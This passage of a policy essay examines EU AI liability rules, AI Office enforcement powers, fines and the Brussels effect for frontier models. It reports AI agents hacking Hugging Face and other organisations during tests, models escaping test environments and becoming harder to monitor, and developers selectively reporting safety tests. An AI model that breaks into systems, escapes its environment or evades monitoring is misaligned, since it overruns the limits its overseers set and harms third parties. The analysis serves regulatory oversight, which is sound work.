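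First, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that the claimant plausibly suspected of causing the damage. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

Second, the court could presume part of the causal connection. Suppose an AI agent deletes the only copy of a small firm's accounts, and the firm can prove that the agent's developer skipped a legally required test. The firm must also prove that skipping the test led to the deletion, which means showing how the agent would have behaved if the developer had run the test and repaired any faults. Under the proposal, the court could presume this link if it was reasonably likely, and the developer would have to disprove it. The firm would still have to prove that the developer was at fault and that the agent's output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk,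 the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year while trying to reduce regulation. The proposal would have given victims of advanced AI only limited help. It was written before ChatGPT appeared, and its duty to disclose evidence covered only high-risk systems, which would usually not have included a general-purpose agent that broke into a company's network. The presumption would have applied more widely, but claimants would first have had to prove a breach of some duty. If Article 2(8) excludes testing from the AI Act, a victim of a test can't rely on Article 55 for that duty and has to find another one in national law.

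The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will close part of the gap for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The withdrawn proposal would have given claimants similar help.

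| The revised directive covers | It leaves out |
| --- | --- |
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| Damage to private property | Property that the owner uses only for business |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for professional purposes |
| Claims by individuals | Claims by companies for their own losses |
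| Commercial software, even if users pay with personal data | Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |

The directive also gives manufacturers defences. A developer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. As in the AI Act, putting into service can include first use in the Union without a sale, so civil courts could also have to decide whether internal deployment counts. In most countries a developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence may be useful to AI developers because the methods for finding dangerous behaviour are still immature. It could even reward the industry for staying ignorant, although a single company can't use its own lack of effort as a defence.

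An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall outside the directive even if it happened in 2027. The claimant would be a company, its data would be professional, and the developer would argue that the model was still being tested. The company could still sue for negligence under national law, but the EU has not harmonised that law for AI. Pandit told AFP that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible when a model hacks a website after its developer has sold the model. The directive partly answers this for injured individuals, because it can hold both the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component liable, but his complaint is mostly justified for businesses.

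The argument about liability was public again in October 2026. Risto Uuk, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told Jahangir that Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and other members of Parliament had joined Benifei in pointing to gaps. Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may give the Commission useful powers, but fines go to the public budget and don't compensate a company whose servers an agent has damaged.

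### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it, even if no regulator has thought of the particular danger. This makes liability attractive for unreleased models, since the company knows far more about them than the authorities do. Clear liability for harm caused by tests would apply whether or not anyone had noticed the tests.

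The incentive is weaker for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has €100 billion in assets, and a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a €2 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard is worth €2 billion a year to society. But the developer can lose at most €100 billion, so the safeguard saves it only €100 million a year in expected damages. If the safeguard costs €250 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

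In general, if a safeguard reduces the probability of harm by Δ*p*, the benefit to society is Δ*p* × *H*, where *H* is the size of the harm. The saving for the company is

Δ*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

where *A* is the company's assets and *q* is the chance that a court makes it pay. In the example, the company has only 5% of the incentive it should have, even if victims are certain to win. With a small start-up, or a subsidiary that holds few assets, the share would be much lower.

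Preventing smaller accidents can make up some of the difference. Suppose the same safeguard also lowers the yearly chance of a €1 billion accident from 30% to 10%. That saves another €200 million a year on average, for a total of €300 million, and the developer now has a reason to buy it. But if victims win only half their cases, the total falls to €150 million and the developer no longer has that reason. Rules on evidence and causation affect how often victims win, so they affect safety as well as fairness.

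This works for dangers that cause many smaller incidents before a major one, as cyberattacks and escapes from test environments probably do. It works badly for biological weapons, because a model could help a terrorist cause a pandemic without having caused any smaller accident first, and investigators might never learn that the terrorist had used it. A lawsuit is also not much of a threat if the harm is so great that the courts no longer function.

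Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that a company can't pay. Insurers would also want to examine a developer's safeguards before setting a price, which would add another outside check. But no insurer can cover trillions of euros, and insurers would have almost no past losses on which to base premiums. European countries have the same problem with nuclear power. They require operators to carry insurance up to a limit and promise some public money for larger accidents. They also license and inspect reactors, because the threat of bankruptcy does little to prevent a meltdown.

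## Can the Commission check and enforce the rules?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had powers over general-purpose models somewhat like those of nuclear inspectors, who can enter a plant, examine the equipment and have the reactor shut down. These powers can make models safer only if the Office can find out when a developer has broken the rules, and if developers expect it to act.

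### From questions to withdrawal

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the formal powers as a series of increasingly severe steps:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
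| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with access to it | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93(1) | Require the developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 93(3) | Make the developer's own promises binding | The developer offers them during talks about a systemic risk |
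| 101 | Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Evaluations can give the Office much better evidence than documents can. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can also ask for more access than the developer's own staff have. With the weights, testers could train a copy of the model to stop refusing dangerous tasks and then see what it can do. The Commission can also have the developer switch off any logging of the testers' work. Otherwise the developer could study the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

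The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution in a small field, but it could rule out some of the best testers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the Scientific Panel and co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

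Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So if the Commission can't carry out a convincing evaluation, it can't order the safeguards.

In urgent cases, the implementing act lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, in particular to keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only prima facie evidence of an infringement, meaning evidence that is convincing unless the developer rebuts it. This could partly make up for the lack of a waiting period in the Code of Practice, but the Office would need the evidence before the release. A developer might also challenge the measure in court, because Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures and an implementing act can't give the Commission powers beyond those in the AI Act.

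The Commission can close a case without a fine by turning the safeguards a developer proposes into binding commitments. This is usually quicker, and the developer knows its own model best. However, the Commission doesn't have to decide whether the developer broke the law, so other companies learn less about what the law requires. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

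Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Some summaries of the Act give 7%, but that ceiling is for prohibited practices such as social scoring. Christoph gives 1% for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers, among other things, misleading answers to national authorities. As Mondaq correctly reports, Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to obstruction as well. If the ceiling for obstruction were lower, a developer with something to hide could risk a smaller fine by refusing to cooperate.

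### What has the Commission done so far?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

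Answering the letters was probably mandatory, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category of simple requests. It obliges the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had also told the European Parliament in June that requests would become mandatory in August.

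Reports also disagree about how many companies received each set of questions from the Commission. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and that a separate set of letters covered safety. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Her figures add up to roughly the total of more than 30 in Borak's report.

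Arab48 therefore seems to have combined the two groups when it reported that more than 30 companies had to explain their safety measures. Ten is within the five to 15 developers the Code's drafters expected, so the letters are not good evidence that the computing threshold covers too many companies.

In the safety letters, the Office asked developers how they secure their models, use external evaluators, and monitor models after release. It also sent guidance on conducting external evaluations. This guidance could be as useful as the questions, because the Code leaves developers a lot of freedom to decide what counts as adequate testing.

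The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, and which models were involved, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according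 to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The article relies on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not publicly announced any evaluation, required measure or fine under the Act's rules for models.

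Formal proceedings would test whether the Act covers models that have not been released. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would apply the rules only once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, not during testing. That position would make it harder to fault the companies for what they did before the escapes.

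### Checking a developer's own evidence

The Office may learn very little from a developer's report even if the report is true. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and Alder tests for it in five ways, each with a 30% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one misses the ability. Alder could then report only that test. The report would look much the same whether or not the model was dangerous, so the Office would have little reason to change its mind.

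This can happen even if Alder is honest. Its staff may believe that the tests with alarming results were badly designed, and look harder for faults in those tests than in the reassuring ones. The Office can reduce the problem by using Article 91 to request the results of every test, including abandoned ones, and the computer records that show when each test ran.

The Office can also repeat some of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results, eight of which are seriously misleading. If the Office repeats four tests chosen at random, it has about a 61% chance of picking at least one of the eight, and if it repeats eight, about 86%. A small team can therefore make misleading reports risky without repeating every test, as long as the developer can't predict which results it will check. This assumes that the Office's testers would recognise a misleading result, which requires them to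 be about as skilled as the developer's own.

Developers also have trouble supplying complete information about incidents. Virkkunen told reporters in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. If a developer doesn't know what its agents did, the Office can't find out by requesting information from it. The Office would do better to ask what the developer's monitoring can detect, and then test that monitoring by having an agent misbehave in a controlled experiment.

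Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make a similar complaint about the whole system in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and how much computing power a developer has used.

Employees could fill some of the gaps. The AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with a developer anonymously report problems in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) also describes a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of model developers. Anonymity may be especially valuable to employees in California,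 where EU law can do little to protect them if their employer finds out. In a small team, though, the details of a complaint may reveal who wrote it.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In June 2026, Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, up from an earlier count of about 125. More than 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The two reports may have counted posts differently, but the unit is small by either count.

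If about ten companies develop the most advanced models, 40 people amount to four per company. The staff have to read every safety framework and Model Report, follow up incidents, answer developers' questions and prepare legal cases that can hold up in court. The Omnibus has also given the Office many AI systems to supervise.

Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Other proposals call for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole Office. None of these proposals is based on a precise measure of the work, but all of them would at least double the size of the safety unit. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, which is more than the EU has available to enforce its rules, even though the institute can't compel developers to do anything.

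The Office can consult the Scientific Panel and hire private evaluators, although few evaluators are qualified and many already work for developers. It depends on the general EU budget because the AI Act does not charge model developers a fee for supervision. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, offers a model for raising money, since it makes the largest platforms pay a yearly fee for their own supervision.

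Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories would make it much harder for developers to leave out unfavourable results. But three people at each of ten companies would take up three-quarters of a 40-person unit. The Office could reduce the staff time needed by sending teams only to the companies with the most capable models, or only during the last weeks of testing.

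The AI Act doesn't clearly allow the Commission to impose such an arrangement. Article 92 gives it access to a model for a particular evaluation, not a permanent place in the company's offices. The Omnibus lets the Office interview people and inspect premises when it investigates AI systems, according to Mondaq, but those powers don't extend to models. The proposal would therefore need either new legislation or the developers' consent, which they could later withdraw.

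### How fast does the EU enforce its digital laws?

The DSA is the closest precedent, because the Commission itself enforces it against the largest platforms. Their main duties began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. Christoph argues that the early proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously long before any fine, but he doesn't measure how their behaviour changed.

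The Commission moved much faster against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. In April 2024, it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards programme because it might be addictive. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. It then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August. The programme was new and not central to TikTok's business, so TikTok lost fairly little by giving it up. An AI developer would probably fight harder to keep its main model.

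Enforcement of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a mixed record. National authorities enforce the law, and the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. The Irish authority opened an inquiry into Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States in August 2020 and fined its owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023. The fine was a record, but about a quarter of the legal maximum of 4% of turnover. The Irish authority hadn't wanted to impose a fine, but the other European authorities overruled it.

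The AI Act avoids that problem, because one authority supervises all model developers. But the Commission has to weigh the case against its other interests, including relations with the United States, and it has fewer experienced staff than it had for the DSA.

Italy's action against OpenAI is a better guide to what might work for AI. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, with more information about its use of personal data, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. The authority didn't fine OpenAI until December 2024, about 20 months after the stop order had changed the company's conduct. The fine was €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

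A two-year case is especially slow for AI because developers release new models every few months. By the time of a decision, the model might have been off the market for a year. The decision could still clarify the law for later models, but it would not reduce the original danger. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Four months in, the Commission had asked many questions but had not yet required anyone to change a model.

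### Would a fine deter a developer?

Suppose Alder had a turnover of €20 billion last year, so its maximum fine is €600 million. If it skips the full risk assessment of a new model, it can release the model two months early and earn an extra €100 million in profit. A company that cared only about money would compare this gain with the expected fine, which is the probability of a fine multiplied by its amount:

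| Size of the fine | Chance of being fined | Expected fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €600 million, the maximum | 50% | €300 million |
| €600 million, the maximum | 10% | €60 million |
| €150 million, a quarter of the maximum | 50% | €75 million |
| €150 million, a quarter of the maximum | 10% | €15 million |

The first row is the only one in which skipping the assessment costs more than it earns. A fine *F* deters a company from taking a gain *G* only if the chance of the fine is greater than *G*/*F*. For Alder, this threshold is 17% if the Commission imposes the maximum fine, and 67% if it imposes a quarter of the maximum, as the Irish authority did with Meta.

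The sum leaves out some losses the company could face. Customers may lose trust in a developer that has broken safety law, and victims can use the Commission's findings in court. Many managers also obey the law without calculating. But a fine several years away may matter little to a company that believes the next few months will decide whether it survives.

Fast growth weakens the deterrent further. If Alder's turnover triples to €60 billion this year, its maximum fine is still €600 million, or 1% of current turnover. That is less than four days of revenue, compared with about 11 days for a company with steady sales. In general, if turnover grows by a factor of *g* in a year, the maximum fine is 3%/*g* of current turnover.

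The maximum fine can rise if the Commission waits. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, and if the AI Act is read the same way, the Commission could impose a fine of up to €1.8 billion next year. But waiting would also leave the dangerous model in use for longer. The maximum fine is the weakest deterrent for a company that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. Such a company could be fined at most €15 million, little more than the rough cost of a training run that reaches the computing threshold.

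Withdrawal from the market can cost far more. If Alder earns a fifth of its €60 billion in the EU, it takes in €1 billion there each month, so a three-month withdrawal would cost it €3 billion in sales. Even if only half of that were profit, a 7% chance of withdrawal would outweigh the €100 million it could gain by skipping the assessment. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that he thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

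Developers may doubt that the Commission would withdraw a popular model. Doing so would also harm the European companies that had built products on it, and the Commission would have to show the Court of Justice that a milder measure wasn't enough. The Commission could more easily justify limiting one dangerous function, or delaying the release of a new model that nobody yet depends on. If a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission can stop the developer from offering the model but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

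The Commission also can't withdraw a model from the market if the developer has never sold it. The model that played the largest role in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI used only for internal research, so withdrawal was not an option. If the Act covers that model at all, the Commission would have to rely on fines or persuade OpenAI to make binding commitments about how it tests its models.

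## How much power does Europe have over foreign developers?

A developer that dislikes the Commission's demands can stop selling in Europe. Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, so EU rules make them safer only if their developers would rather comply than leave. Developers that stay could still sell a safer version in Europe and a less safe one elsewhere. That would protect Europeans poorly, because someone abroad could use the less safe version to make a pathogen or attack European networks.

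Supporters of EU regulation hope for a "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in 2012. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules even in countries where no law requires it. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

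### Bradford's five conditions

According to Bradford, EU rules spread when the EU has a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also protect consumers, who can't easily move away, and the product must be costly to split by region. Siegmann and Anderljung adapted these conditions to AI a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

The EU has about 450 million consumers. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned about 23% in Europe. Both figures include countries outside the EU, and most of the revenue comes from advertising, so they are only a rough guide to what AI developers earn in the EU. Unlisted companies don't have to publish a regional breakdown.

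Suppose a developer earns €12 billion of its €60 billion annual turnover in the EU, and half of that €12 billion is profit. It would lose €6 billion a year by leaving, so it should stay unless compliance costs more than that. A start-up with 2% of its sales in the EU might leave over a much smaller compliance cost.

The EU adopted binding rules for the most capable models before the United States did, which gave companies a reason to build their procedures around those rules. But the EU has few people to enforce them.

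Strictness matters because EU rules that only require what companies already do won't change how those companies behave abroad. If ALLAI is right that the Code of Practice largely formalises the leading developers' existing practices, a Brussels effect would mainly change the less careful companies.

Bradford's condition about consumers holds in the sense that a developer selling in Europe can't escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters. But Siegmann and Anderljung broaden the condition to include whether customers would buy less if the rules made a product worse or more expensive. AI customers can switch suppliers quickly. The German search engine Ecosia replaced OpenAI's models with those of Mistral, a French developer, in May 2026. By October it had dropped Mistral for open models, including Chinese ones, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*.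 All these models are subject to the same law, so switching undermines the rules only if the Commission enforces them less firmly against some developers than others.

### Which safeguards spread worldwide?

The fifth condition, the cost of splitting a product by region, depends on the safeguard. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change "early forking" when a developer has to make it at an early stage and then maintain two separate products. The earlier the two versions separate, the more work the developer has to do twice.

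Suppose Alder removes research on dangerous pathogens from its training data. Alder would lose €50 million in sales to laboratories outside Europe because its model would lack this knowledge. To keep those sales, it would have to train a second model for €500 million, so it is cheaper to sell the filtered model everywhere.

Now suppose EU rules lead Alder to delay a release by two months for more testing. Delaying it worldwide would cost €100 million in profit, of which €80 million comes from outside the EU. Alder can avoid losing the €80 million by blocking only European accounts for those two months, and the blocking itself costs almost nothing. Customers in the rest of the world would then get the model before the tests were complete.

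| Safeguard | What a Europe-only version would take | Probable reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing dangerous training data | A second training run | Worldwide |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Separate weights, since a thief can use any copy | Worldwide |
| Training the model to refuse requests | A second round of fine-tuning, which is fairly cheap | Uncertain |
| Filtering users' requests | A different setting for each country | May stop at the border |
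| Delaying release or vetting users | A check on where the customer is | May stop at the border |

Tests are a special case because even if Alder ran an evaluation only to comply with EU law, its managers in California would learn the result. If it showed that the model was dangerous and they fixed only the version sold in Europe, they would have to explain to a court or a journalist why they hadn't protected Americans too.

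Siegmann and Anderljung thought there could be a de facto Brussels effect for foundation models, as many people then called general-purpose models, if developers had to change them fundamentally to comply. The Code rarely requires such changes, because it lets developers choose their safeguards, including ones they can switch off outside Europe. This flexibility helps developers adapt to new science, but it also makes a Brussels effect less likely.

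### Products withheld from Europe

Technology companies have repeatedly launched AI products later in Europe than elsewhere, and the AI Act often gets the blame. The best-known cases mostly have other causes:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in 180 other countries and territories | Privacy: the Irish authority wanted more information |
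| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | Privacy: the Irish authority objected to training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in April 2025, about five months after the first American users | Competition: Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which opens large platforms to rivals |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta's licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Disputed: Meta cited unpredictable regulation, and press reports pointed to privacy law |
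| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived at the end of February 2025, over two months late | Unclear: OpenAI named no particular law |

All these delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started to apply. A company could have held a product back in anticipation of those duties, but OpenAI also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply and privacy law resembles the EU's. Companies' explanations are also weak evidence, since companies have an interest in blaming a law they want to change.

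These cases therefore give little support to the claim that safety rules drive models out of Europe. They show that large companies are willing to leave European customers without a product for months, but most of the products eventually arrived, and some of the delays let a regulator obtain changes first. So a company's threat to withhold one feature is more credible than a threat to abandon the whole market.

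### The long wait for Claude Mythos

In 2026 Europeans lost access to two leading models because of an order from the US government. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, and limited it to selected partners. The UK AI Security Institute was soon testing the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe surveyed by Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it hadn't been able to test the model.

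In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access, and they began to negotiate over its scope. The US government intervened on 12 June, ordering Anthropic to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from everyone who wasn't a US national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). Fable 5 is a more restricted version of Mythos 5, meant for the public. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* explains that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it had no practical way to sort its users by nationality. The government suspected that users could bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic disputed.

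Some companies, including the American security firm Dragos, kept access to the older preview. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that ENISA was cut off. But Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes ENISA as still negotiating at that point, so it may have lost a promise of access rather than a working account.

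Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported on 27 June that the US government had let Anthropic restore the model to certain American organisations. The government lifted the wider restriction a few days later. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, coordinate its release procedures with the US government and report malicious activity to federal officials. It also reports that both models became available in Europe again, but Business Standard found that foreign institutions were still waiting for Mythos. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not test.

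The export order explains only part of this delay. The order lasted about three weeks, and the negotiations over scope had begun before it. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). American developers could therefore share their best models with the EU if they wanted to and their government didn't object.

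The US government may object more often in future. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico sources cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The Greek news site Enikos reports that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 as soon as possible. Testing models in the US first gives American defenders time to fix their systems before more people can use a dangerous model. But European hospitals and power companies, which use much of the same software, have to wait for access.

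ENISA depended on Anthropic's goodwill because it has no power under the AI Act to demand access to a model. The AI Office has had that power since August, but the power may not help with a model like Mythos 5.1. If only American organisations can use a model, its developer can argue that it hasn't placed the model on the EU market. Even if the Act applies, the developer could face contradictory orders. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, while deliberately breaking American export law is a crime in the United States. An American company would almost certainly obey the American government.

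Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that a Brussels effect was more likely than a "Washington effect", because the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU. They were thinking of rules for products on a market, and didn't foresee that the US government could send an order to one company and change what customers all over the world can use.

Such control may not last. Solicitors Journal compares the order with American attempts in the 1990s to restrict the export of strong encryption, which failed once anyone could get the software for free. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to control than encryption software. But if downloadable models become as capable, a similar order would mostly hurt American companies.

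### American pressure and European dependence

In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In December, after the Commission had fined X under the Digital Services Act, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, and named Mistral among them. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the United States. The December measures were a response to rules for online platforms, but the Commission should expect a similar response if it penalises an American AI developer.

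A trade dispute could cost Europe far more than a fine would bring in. The EU sold roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariffs on those goods would add about €5.3 billion a year, nearly three times the maximum fine of €1.8 billion for a company with Alder's turnover of €60 billion. American buyers would pay part of the tariff, but European exporters would still press the Commission to avoid it.

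An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology, The New Indian Express reports. The June shutdown exposed this dependence. European researchers lost models they had built into their work, according to IO+, which also quotes the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, as speaking of a "kill switch". The Commission's spokesman called the shutdown another illustration of why Europe needs technological sovereignty.

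The Commission estimates that technological independence would cost Europe at least €500 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. It is mobilising about €30 billion, or 6% of that sum, for seven large computing centres called "AI gigafactories". IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that a plan von der Leyen received on 30 November would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. An EU envoy estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Europe is unlikely to replace American models in that time, so its dependence on them will probably still limit the Commission when it decides its first cases.

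Europe has some leverage over American developers because they need the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce them. But the Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses exports of these machines, and the US government could retaliate because ASML relies on American components. Blocking exports would also be far out of proportion to a dispute over a late safety report.

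A leading European developer would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign developers, and the Commission could inspect it more easily than a company in California. But having one would not necessarily make AI safer, because one more company would be competing at the frontier, and European governments might want to shield it from strict rules.

### Chinese and downloadable models

The AI Act applies the same rules to Chinese and American developers. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before it sells a general-purpose model there, so that the AI Office has someone to contact. A developer that releases its model under a free licence is exempt, unless the model carries systemic risk.

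A developer may deny that the law applies. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights and run the model themselves. Regulators would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe.

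The Commission could put pressure on the European companies that use such a model, or on the platforms that host it. Its guidelines partly do this by treating a company that builds the model into a product for Europe as the model's developer, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's market. This closes a loophole, but it can leave a small firm with duties it cannot fulfil because it never saw the training data or the early tests.

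European authorities can at least test downloadable models without permission. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are examining several Chinese models alongside American and European ones. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, the Centre runs them on its own protected computers and negotiated no special access with their developers. Testers can therefore start on the day a Chinese model appears, whereas ENISA waited months for Mythos. But if they find a serious danger, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

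### Von der Leyen's proposal to pace the frontier

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". She was responding to the heads of AI companies who had called for slower work on self-improving models. She also announced joint work with Canada, Britain and others on testing and verifying models, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

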